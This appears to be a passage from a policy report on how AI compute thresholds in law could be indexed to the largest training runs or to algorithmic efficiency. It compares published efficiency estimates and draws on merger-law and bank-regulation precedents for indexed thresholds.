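The simulation gave 23 models above the 10^25 threshold by the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch had found. Epoch's June 2025 tally of 33 models, or up to 55 with the uncertain ones, was on course for the forecast range of 32 to 64 by December. There is no comparable later count.

The forecast for the number of models above 10^26 looks too high. Three models have published estimates above that level, which is just inside the range forecast for the end of 2025 but far below the 12 to 38 forecast for the end of 2026. Secrecy could account for some of the gap, but it is a weaker explanation now that McCandlish has put most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10^26, because Anthropic had seemed likely to supply several of the missing models.

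The indexed threshold, a tenth of Grok-3's compute, is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list has five models from the first half of 2025 with estimates above that, including Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Five more models from the same months have no numerical estimate. A half-year count of either 5 or 10 is compatible with a forecast of 7 to 25 for the full year.

The largest training runs appear to have stopped growing. If they have, a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run has stayed near 5 × 10^25 FLOP while other companies' budgets have kept growing. The number of models above the threshold should therefore be rising, as it did in the simulation for 2024. Indexing keeps the regulator's workload steady only while the largest run keeps its lead over the others.

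### Estimating runs that nobody publishes

Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so a regulator without the power to demand the figures would have to rely on outside estimates of the reference run. Any error would carry over to the threshold, so an estimate twice the true figure would double the threshold for every company. A company that wanted to dispute its duties would have to challenge a third party's estimate of a competitor's training compute.

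GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shows how large the errors could be. Epoch AI's list puts its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the figure low-precision. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of pre-training GPT-4.5 at around $200 million and the cost of Grok 4 at around $500 million. At the same cost per operation as Grok 4, $200 million would have bought about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the listed figure. This comparison is rough, because prices differ between companies and the article offers its costs as illustrations, but a drafter should still expect gaps of this size.

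The reference can be biased in either direction. Unknown runs make it too low, which keeps the threshold low and covers extra models. The largest of many uncertain estimates, however, is quite likely to be too high. Using the fifth-largest run reduces the harm from a single bad estimate, but requires the regulator to have reasonable estimates for at least five developers instead of one.

Epoch AI points out that if a developer uses a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. If a law counts that compute for the models it covers, it must also count it for the reference run.

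### When the largest model is not the best

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. According to Epoch AI, it very likely took less compute to train. Until then, each whole-number GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern.

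Epoch thinks this happened because post-training became more valuable. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. New techniques for training reasoning models then made it worthwhile to use more compute for post-training. In Epoch's example, a developer who used to need $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now get the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the test. OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks the company lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, and faced pressure from competitors. Transformer quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, who believes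 OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

When GPT-5 was released, a threshold of one-tenth of the largest known training run would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 used less than that and could have fallen above or below the threshold. A law meant for the most advanced models might therefore have excluded OpenAI's new flagship because xAI had completed a larger training run.

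The problem is worse with the 2026 figures. A threshold set at a tenth of the 10^27 FLOP that Sacks attributes to leading models would be 10^26 FLOP. By McCandlish's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below it, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. A smaller k would cover them, but a drafter could not know how small to make it without figures that companies keep secret.

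Epoch AI expected the decline in training compute to be temporary. Post-training compute had been growing by as much as tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would soon make up a large part of the total. Further progress would then require bigger runs again, so Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5. A year later, the largest run on Epoch's list was still Grok 4. Even if the largest runs start growing again, they may not produce the best models. Epoch notes that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest runs were growing fivefold a year.

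A drafter also has to decide whether the threshold should fall if the largest runs get smaller. A threshold tied to "the largest run to date" never falls unless someone corrects an estimate, whereas one tied to "the largest run completed in the past 12 months" can fall as well as rise. Drafters may make this choice unintentionally through their wording.

### One company's run and everyone's duties

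Under a largest-run rule, a developer that trains an unusually large model raises the threshold, which frees competitors from their duties if their models now fall below it. This can happen without anyone intending it, but a company could also do it deliberately. If the threshold is one-tenth of the largest run, raising it from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP takes a run of 10^27 FLOP, which would cost about $1 billion at the price per FLOP that Epoch estimates xAI paid for Grok 4. Few companies would spend that much to avoid safety reports. Exaggerating the size of a run costs nothing, though, so a regulator should not accept an announcement as proof.

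A more serious objection is that models leave coverage without becoming safer. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 4.5-fold a year, a model that sets the record falls below a threshold of one-tenth of the largest run about 18 months later. It is still as capable as it was at release, and more people may be using it.

One remedy is to compare each model only with the threshold in force when its training starts, and keep covering those that exceed it. Duties such as incident reporting would then last as long as the model is in use. But the number of covered models would no longer be steady. The yearly medians add up to about 60 models from 2025 to 2028, well below the roughly 142 that a fixed 10^25 threshold would add over the same period. The remedy also treats similar models differently, since a company that trains an equally large model two years later may have no duties. That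 is defensible only if regulators have by then learned that such models are safe. Kumar and Manning accept that the case for an indexed threshold depends on whether risk comes from a model's own compute or from its position relative to the largest run.

### Reporting to the regulator in confidence

The best way to address the secrecy problem is to require developers to report their training compute confidentially to the regulator, which would calculate the reference run and publish only the threshold. The notification duties in the EU AI Act and the revoked Executive Order 14110 are precedents, and Heim and Koessler note that cloud providers could confirm the figures. Auditors could check the reported figures, which would replace estimates that may be off by a factor of two or three.

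However, the formula can reveal the confidential figure. If the law sets k at 0.1 and the regulator announces a threshold of 6.3 × 10^25, anyone can calculate that a developer has completed a run of 6.3 × 10^26, and competitors can probably guess which one. The regulator could round the threshold to 1, 2 or 5 times a power of ten, or use the geometric mean of several developers' runs, which hides each company's figure better.

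Reporting has two limits that rounding cannot fix. A regulator can require reports only from companies in its jurisdiction, so a large run in another country would still enter the calculation as an estimate or not at all. A lower, fixed threshold also has to determine who must report. If that threshold were indexed too, a mistaken increase could exempt the companies whose reports are needed to correct it.

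None of this helps with capable models that take little compute to train, so a law needs a second test for them that does not depend on the largest run. Limiting how far the threshold can move each year would soften a jump like the one Grok-3 would have caused, but the threshold would still move toward the wrong level.

### The AI Diffusion rule

The United States briefly adopted a threshold with a moving reference point. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion rule. It required a licence to export the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The rule exempted weights published for anyone to download.

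The published models also determined which closed ones the rule controlled. As WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains, the rule left out closed models less powerful than the most powerful published one, and measured power by the number of training operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, confirms that this applied even to closed models above 10^26. In effect:

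threshold for closed models = 10^26 or the compute of the largest published model, whichever is greater

In the general formula, k is 1, the reference is the largest published run, and 10^26 is a minimum. There is no measurement date or delay, so the threshold would have risen on the day somebody released a large enough model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the scale as able to "float upwards". The threshold had not yet risen, because BIS knew of no published model above 10^26.

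Letting models drop out of coverage makes more sense in an export control than in a safety law. BIS wanted to keep the most advanced weights away from hostile governments and terrorists. It declined to control models below 10^26 operations partly because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so controls would have been ineffective. The same reasoning applies to a closed model once anyone can download an equally good one.

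But the number of training operations is a poor guide to whether a downloadable model is as capable as a closed one. BIS noted that developers of closed models had proprietary methods that got more capability from the same compute. A published model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would therefore have lifted export controls on more capable closed models trained with the same compute. The publisher could have been foreign, so a Chinese laboratory's release might have loosened American controls on American models. Companies would also have had to classify their own models by comparing them with somebody else's, with help from government guidance or technical opinions, and ArentFox Schiff expected this to be difficult.

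For computing hardware, the rule instead limited how much chip capacity certain approved data-centre operators could install in each country. BIS published the limits in advance, quarter by quarter. They rose eightfold, from 633 million units of processing performance at the start of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS set them to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it believed developers would need for the most advanced models. This also ties the limits to the largest training runs, but through a forecast instead of a measurement. Companies could see the limits years ahead, and nobody had to disclose a training run. The drawback is that a wrong forecast stays in force until officials change it. BIS planned to review the limits for later years annually.

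Neither mechanism had time to produce evidence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS announced it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its enforcement staff not to apply the requirements due to take effect on 15 May 2025. The rule is a precedent for writing a moving reference point into law, but nobody has yet seen how one works in practice.

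## Indexing to algorithmic efficiency

To keep the law covering the same level of capability, whatever the size of the largest training runs, a drafter needs a formula that lowers the threshold as methods improve. The arithmetic is easy, but the drafter has to choose a rate of improvement, and published estimates range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year.

### Effective compute and the formula

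If today's methods need a third as many operations as a base year's methods to get the same result, a run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every *h* months. After *t* months, a developer needs only 2^(−t/h) times as much as at the start, so a threshold that tracks that capability has to fall in proportion:

threshold after *t* months = T0 × 2^(−t/h)

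T0 is the threshold on the base date. Researchers often give a yearly factor instead of a halving time, and the two are related by

yearly factor = 2^(12/h)

A halving time of eight months is therefore an improvement of about 2.8-fold a year.

An indexed threshold depends heavily on its base date. The figure of 10^26 first appeared in the executive order of October 2023, and California's legislature passed its law in September 2025. With a halving time of eight months, the threshold in December 2026 would be about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP if indexing started from the first date and about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP if it started from the second. A clause that doesn't specify a base date therefore leaves a sevenfold difference open to dispute.

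Multiplying compute by a single efficiency figure also assumes that better methods help small and large runs equally. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies this assumption as a weakness in current estimates, and it is a serious one for a falling threshold.

### Estimating the halving time

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Its researchers collected 231 language models, the earliest from 2012, and compared their loss, or error in predicting text. They fitted an equation in which loss falls if a model has more parameters, has more training data or comes out in a later year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, sets out the equation. Its data term is:

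loss due to limited data = (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−b × years)

Here B is a constant, D is the amount of training data, β measures how much extra data helps, and b measures how much a later release date helps with the same amount of data. One year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the data by e^(b/β). A matching term covers parameters, and the two terms together give the saving in compute.

Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training.

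That interval is out of date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, gives the same central estimate of about 3-fold a year but a 95% interval of 1.5- to 64-fold, calculated from updated data. In halving times, the interval has widened from 5–14 months to roughly 2–20 months. A legislator who used the 2024 range would be assuming more precision than Ho now reports.

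Whitfill's more basic objection is that the equation treats all developers as having equally good methods in any given year. In practice, methods differ, and developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If developers with better methods tend to use less data, the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates the effect of time. Experiments that vary the data while keeping the method fixed put β at about 0.37, but the 2024 fit gave about 0.04. Because the rate of progress is b/β, a value of β that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Taken at face value, correcting β would lengthen a halving time of eight months to six years.

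Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and accepts that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the developers with the best methods use the most data. McCandlish's account of Anthropic reaching the frontier with less compute fits the first pattern, but one company is weak evidence about the whole industry. Ho concedes that the objection could be devastating.

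A newer method replaces loss with test scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. This avoids a problem with individual benchmarks, which new models soon max out. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. (This *b* is a level, unlike the yearly rate in the 2024 equation.) If *b* rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central values were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for *k*, which gives about sixfold a year, or a halving time of 4.6 months.

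To estimate *k*, the researchers needed models of different sizes built with the same methods. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta. The estimated rate is 5-fold a year for LLaMA, 4-fold for LLaMA 2 and 20-fold for LLaMA 3.1. The researchers distrusted the last figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. The industry-wide rate therefore depends heavily on twelve models from one company, and the 95% intervals across the three families run from 1- to 50-fold a year.

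### Why the newer estimates disagree

Some of the spread is ordinary noise from small datasets, but the researchers are also measuring different things.

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because the gains depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared older and newer methods by training small models with each. The Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Most other improvements they tested gave the same modest benefit at every size. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 models, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. They attribute 88% of that gain (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes that help large runs most,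 the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only 20-fold.

The legal index uses a rate of efficiency gains measured on large models to lower the threshold towards smaller models, where the gains may have been much smaller. The index could then cover developers whose models never reached the capability it is supposed to track.

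Gundlach and colleagues also show that the rate of algorithmic improvement depends on the starting point. In their example, a series of ever larger modern models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers, over which it has a constant twofold advantage. A law passed in 2026 starts from 2026 methods, so a historical average that includes the switch from LSTMs is little help in predicting how fast methods will improve after that.

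This result warrants some caution. The experiments left out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data, and they used tiny models, so the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude. Ho also points out that capabilities kept improving over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most progress comes from scale.

Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold and newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. The combined improvement was only 1.57-fold a year, a halving time of about 18 months. Patel and Han expect their method to miss gains that appear only in large models, and they think careful data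 selection may matter less at that scale. They also used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and expect that coding or problem-solving tests would have produced very different numbers.

The choice of test matters in other work too. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of image recognition, found that one common method could give rates of progress about ten times apart, depending on whether the researcher chose an easy or a hard performance level. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

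The highest estimates come from measuring how quickly later models match earlier ones with less compute. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, compared the first model to reach each of a series of scores on a combined index of ten benchmarks with later models that matched it using less compute. From 2023 to 2025, the median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgment of each score level was 57-fold. Rates at individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, which one commenter took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The commenter also argued that wasteful models such as Grok-3 make poor starting points because almost anyone can match them with less compute. When Scher excluded Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. Scher forecast a 20-fold rate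 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold. The commenter, taking Scher's data at face value, predicted a fall of about 13-fold at one score level, so the two disagreed more about the method than about the speed.

Catching up differs from advancing the frontier because later developers can copy the methods of the company that got there first or train on its model's outputs. Forecasting how capable the best models will become requires the frontier rate. But keeping a threshold at a constant level of capability requires the catch-up rate, which tracks the least compute with which any developer can reach that capability. The catch-up rate is therefore closest to the law's purpose, but estimates of it vary the most.

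Several estimates put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, but they do not all measure training efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with halving times between 6 and 8 months. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), bases its estimate on the falling price of running openly available models. A model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train, so this is the wrong figure for a training threshold. Tadepalli (2026) uses the running-cost figure in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* because that paper is about how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could support.

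Published summaries also differ on the rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives 3- to 60-fold. Ho's personal best guess, after allowing for post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

### Who the law would cover after three years

Even the original 2024 range of halving times, 5 to 14 months, produces very different thresholds. After three years, a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 7 × 10^23 FLOP with a 5-month halving time and about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP with a 14-month one, a 25-fold difference.

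GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would be above both thresholds. Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^24, would be above only the lower one. A run of 7 × 10^23 FLOP costs perhaps a few million dollars at 2025 prices, which many startups and some publicly funded laboratories could afford.

The later estimates spread the results much further:

| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Yearly factor | Halving time (months) | 10^26 FLOP becomes, after 3 years |
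|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small training experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 18 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 | 11 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI (2024) | Loss of 231 models | 2.8 | 8 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores, frontier models | 6 | 4.6 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Ho's best guess (2026) | All training, including post-training | 10 | 3.6 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
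| Scher, median | Catching up with earlier models | 16 | 3 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up with earlier models | 57 | 2 | 5.4 × 10^20 |

The thresholds in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of almost 50,000. A single Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed could exceed the bottom threshold in about three weeks, so a law indexed at that rate would in effect cover anyone willing to run a decent graphics card for long enough.

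A threshold that keeps falling will eventually reach the amount of compute a single chip can perform. An A100 can perform about 10^22 operations in a year. A threshold that starts at 10^26 would fall to that level in about five and a half years if it halved every 5 months, or fifteen and a half years if it halved every 14. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, argues that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Drafters who don't share that aim would still face this problem. An efficiency index can keep a compute threshold accurate for some years, but if methods keep improving, the law will eventually need another test.

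### Distillation and computation at the time of use

Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. This single technique reduced training compute more than thirtyfold. An index with an eight-month halving time would take about three and a half years to adjust by that much.

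Most estimates of efficiency handle distillation badly. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their analysis because the compute total for a student model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. A threshold indexed to their rate would fall too slowly to cover many distilled models. Scher's catch-up rates come closer to what distillation allows, but they also include improvements that don't depend on a teacher. Changing *h* cannot fix this, because the compute that distillation saves depends on whether a developer has access to a strong teacher.

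*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by Harned for the law firm Fenwick, describes how a company might use distillation in Europe. The company trains a teacher model with more than 10^25 FLOP and never offers it there, then sells a student model that is nearly as capable but took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Harned doubts that this would work, because the EU AI Act also lets regulators identify high-impact models through benchmarks and other technical evidence. The Act's recital on synthetic data may also close part of the gap if "generation" covers the compute used to train the teacher as well as the compute used to produce its outputs, which is unclear from the text.

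The damage is limited because distillation spreads a capability that a larger model already has and doesn't let a developer reach a new level of capability with the same compute. If the law covers the larger model, a regulator will at least have seen the capability before smaller models acquire it.

Extra inference compute, the computation used to run a model, is harder to deal with. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), the usual source for the tradeoff between training and inference compute, estimate that a developer could cut training compute roughly tenfold and keep the same performance by using 10 to 100 times as much computation on each answer.

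That rate predates reasoning models. Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that switching from conventional to reasoning models improved performance on science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, though each answer costs much more. A smooth index with a halving time of eight months takes about 27 months to fall tenfold. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in late 2024 and competitors followed within months, so an index set before then would have fallen well behind the actual gains.

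Neither exchange rate is suitable for a legal formula. Both vary with the task, and the gains on problems with checkable answers may not extend to the abilities a regulator worries about. A developer training a model also cannot know how much compute customers will later use to run it. Hardware requirements provide some protection. Barnett notes that if dangerous performance takes a great deal of inference compute, only operators of large clusters will be able to achieve it.

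### Effective compute in companies' own policies

AI companies have used effective compute to decide when a model needs new safety tests. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase. OpenAI's framework of the same year used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Later versions of Anthropic's policy split testing into a preliminary assessment and a comprehensive one, and made a fourfold increase one of the triggers for the comprehensive assessment.

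Errors in estimating the rate of algorithmic progress matter much less for these triggers than for an index. Suppose a company's training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Effective compute then rises fourfold in a little over six months if the company's methods improve 3-fold a year, and in a little over four months if they improve 10-fold. Mistaking one rate for the other changes the date of the next test by two months, but in a legal index it puts the threshold off by a factor of 37 after three years. The company also starts again from a new baseline after each round of tests, so errors don't accumulate, and it can measure its own methods with experiments that no outsider can run.

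The triggers have since become less prominent. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the chapter on capability assessment, which had contained the fourfold trigger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the rewrite as substantial. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, instead has a chapter on risk reports, with separate rules on their scope and timing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also revised their frameworks. A drafter citing one of the original multiples as current industry practice should check the latest text.

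Companies can decide when to test a model without using effective compute. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes testing during training and before and after deployment. Testing at those stages requires no estimate of algorithmic progress.

### Whether an estimate can carry legal duties

No published estimate is firm enough to decide by itself, several years ahead, which companies have legal duties. The central figures in the table imply thresholds that differ by more than four orders of magnitude. A company just above the threshold could produce a respectable study supporting one ten times higher, and a regulator could produce another supporting one ten times lower. If the law adopted whatever rate a named institute publishes, a change in that institute's dataset or statistical method could create or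 remove duties even if no model had changed.

There is still a reasonable case for a rough index. A fixed threshold assumes zero efficiency progress, which is hard to defend if the law is meant to track capability. Patel and Han's rate, the slowest in the table, would lower a threshold of 10^26 to 2.6 × 10^25 in three years. Even the six-year halving time that follows from Whitfill's criticism would lower it to about 7 × 10^25 over the same period. The estimates of speed vary enormously, but nearly all show efficiency improving. The best counterargument comes from Gundlach and colleagues, whose results allow for the possibility that progress relative to today's methods is close to zero at a given scale. That seems unlikely because cheaper models have recently matched older ones, though some of the cheaper models were distilled.

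A cautious drafter could therefore choose a halving time near the slow end, such as 18 months, and apply it for only a year or two before the evidence is reviewed, because errors in the halving time compound. After one year, halving times of 5 and 14 months give thresholds of 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25, which differ by less than a factor of three. That is not much worse than the error in estimating an undisclosed model's compute from its test scores. A longer period would be especially risky if the threshold could only fall, because an overestimate of algorithmic progress could not be reversed.

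Better data would help more than a better formula. Ho blames the uncertainty mainly on a shortage of good data, including training compute totals that companies don't disclose. A regulator that receives those totals in confidence could compare them with test results and estimate the catch-up rate from far more models than Scher had. The regulator would still have to choose the tests, decide how to count distilled models, and run or commission experiments to separate the effects of better methods from those of larger scale.

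Until then, a slow index would correct only part of the problem. If the true rate is sixfold a year, a threshold that halves every 18 months will be about 54 times too high after three years, compared with 216 times for a fixed threshold.

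## How indexed thresholds work in merger, bank and platform law

No country has used an indexed compute threshold long enough to show how well one works. American merger law has adjusted a threshold by formula every year since 2005, and anyone can check the result using published statistics. The EU's law on large online platforms and American banking rules use other designs. The American rule on reporting large cash transactions shows the effect of leaving a threshold unadjusted.

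### The merger threshold from 1976 to 2026

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice before they complete a large merger or acquisition. The companies must then wait, usually for 30 days, while the agencies decide whether the deal might reduce competition. If it might, the agencies can issue a "second request" for more information. The value of a deal is therefore a first filter, and Heim and Koessler want to use compute in the same way.

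The original Act covered purchases that left the buyer holding more than $15 million of the other company's shares and assets, or at least 15% of them, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Congress left those figures unchanged for 24 years, while gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country's residents and companies produce, grew 5.4-fold, based on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Gross National Product (GNP); Total, Transactions*. A $15 million deal had become much smaller relative to the economy, and businesses complained that the threshold was too low.

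In December 2000 Congress raised the threshold to $50 million and dropped the 15% alternative, effective 1 February 2001. Congress chose the new level by judgment, and it matches no single index. Consumer prices had roughly tripled since 1976, so adjusting for them would have given about $45 million, while adjusting for GNP growth would have given about $82 million.

The same amendments ordered yearly adjustments from fiscal year 2005:

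threshold = $50 million × GNP for the latest fiscal year ÷ GNP for the year ending September 2003

Congress borrowed the method from a 1990 amendment on people who serve as directors of competing companies. Under that provision (OpenJurist, *15 U.S.C. § 19*), the amounts "shall be increased (or decreased)" with GNP as determined by the Commerce Department "or its successor". The FTC must publish the new figures by 31 January. It calculates each adjustment from the original $50 million rather than the previous year's figure, so rounding errors don't build up. The law also specifies the base year, which avoids the sort of dispute that could arise over an undated efficiency index.

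The current threshold, which took effect on 17 February 2026, is $133.9 million, according to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026). The calculation uses figures from FRED's *Gross National Product (GNP)*, which are $31,116.469 billion for the third quarter of 2025, as published that December, and $11,621.172 billion for the third quarter of 2003.

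$50 million × 31,116.469 ÷ 11,621.172 = $133.9 million

The same ratio raises the Act's $200 million threshold, above which the size of the companies no longer matters, to $535.5 million, again matching the FTC's notice. But the ratio uses GNP for a single quarter, expressed at an annual rate, while the statute refers to GNP for the fiscal year. Averaging the four quarters of each fiscal year raises the $50 million threshold to $134.0 million instead of $133.9 million. The clause has worked for two decades and still has two plausible readings, but nobody has much reason to care about a difference of $100,000.

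The threshold has fallen twice. In 2010, after the financial crisis, it fell from $65.2 million to $63.4 million. In 2021, after the first months of the pandemic, it fell from $94 million to $92 million, as Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Thresholds Adjust Downward for Just Second Time Ever* (2021) reports. The second cut now looks too large. It lowered the threshold by 2.1%, but in FRED's revised data GNP fell by only 0.4% between the third quarters of 2019 and 2020. The FTC used the best figures it had, but with the revised data the formula would have given about $94.3 million, so the threshold was about 2.4% too low.

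### What the 2001 increase did, and what indexing did

The number of reported deals fell sharply after 2000, but indexing had nothing to do with it.

| Fiscal year | Threshold at year's end | Deals reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | $15 million | 1,529 |
| 2000 | $15 million | 4,926 |
| 2001 | $50 million | 2,376 |
| 2002 | $50 million | 1,187 |
| 2003 | $50 million | 1,014 |
| 2009 | $65.2 million | 716 |
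| 2021 | $92 million | 3,520 |
| 2025 | $126.4 million | 2,006 |

Monthly counts from the FTC and Department of Justice (2002) help separate the effect of the new threshold from that of the merger market. In the four months before the change, companies reported 13% fewer deals than in the same months a year earlier. In the eight months after it, they reported 975 deals, down 71% from 3,319 a year earlier.

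The new threshold explains perhaps two-thirds of that drop. In the FTC and Department of Justice's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2000* (2001), 47% of deals were worth less than $50 million. Removing that share from the 3,319 would have left about 1,750. Most of the remaining fall, to 975, probably came from a slump in mergers. The total value of reported deals fell from about $3 trillion to about $1 trillion over the two fiscal years, and losing the deals under $50 million can account for at most about $110 billion of that.

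Raising the threshold exempted deals under $50 million from reporting, though such deals had led to 22 of the 98 investigations with second requests in fiscal 2000. The agencies had looked closely at about 1% of these smaller deals, compared with 3% of the larger ones, so the exempted deals were less suspicious on average but not all harmless. The agencies can still challenge an unreported deal, but they have to find out about it first.

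Since 2005 the index has kept the threshold at a constant fraction of GNP, so Congress has not had to revisit the number and companies can predict next year's threshold to within a few per cent. The agencies' workload has still varied, with almost five times as many deals reported in 2021 as in 2009. There is also no evidence that keeping the threshold at a constant fraction of GNP is the best way to protect competition.

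Congress indexed the deal sizes that determine which of the Act's filing fees a company pays, but not the fees themselves. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces New Decreased HSR Filing Thresholds for 2021* lists fees of $45,000, $125,000 and $280,000, the same as in 2001. In December 2022, Congress replaced them with fees tied to consumer prices.

### GNP or prices

A threshold indexed to GNP rises with both inflation and real economic growth, while one indexed to prices rises only with inflation. If Congress had indexed the merger threshold to consumer prices from 2003, the threshold would now be about $88 million instead of $133.9 million. A GNP index keeps the merger threshold in proportion to a growing economy, much as an index tied to the largest training runs would keep a compute threshold in proportion to those runs as they grow.

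A price index and an efficiency index both correct for a change in what a unit is worth, but in opposite directions. To keep its meaning, a dollar threshold has to rise with inflation because each dollar buys less, while a compute threshold has to fall as training methods improve because each operation produces more.

American bank regulators chose to index thresholds to prices. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, had set some of its thresholds at fixed dollar amounts. According to the National Law Review's *Reminder of Final Rule Adjusting and Indexing Part 363 Thresholds* (2026), one of them required yearly independent audits of banks with assets of $500 million or more. FDIC staff did not want inflation to push banks under stricter rules when their real size and riskiness had not changed.

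In November 2025 the FDIC adopted a final rule, *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, that raised the old figures to make up for past inflation and then indexed them. It doubled the audit threshold to $1 billion. The index is a version of the consumer price index based on the spending of wage earners and clerical workers. According to RegAlert's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* (2025), the FDIC adjusts the figures every two years, or sooner if cumulative inflation passes 8%. The rule has applied only since January 2026, so it has no track record yet.

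Congress and the FDIC each reset an outdated threshold before indexing it. Because an index adjusts a threshold from its starting level, indexing the 10^26 threshold without first checking whether it is still right would carry forward any mistake in it.

### A threshold that waits for a large enough change

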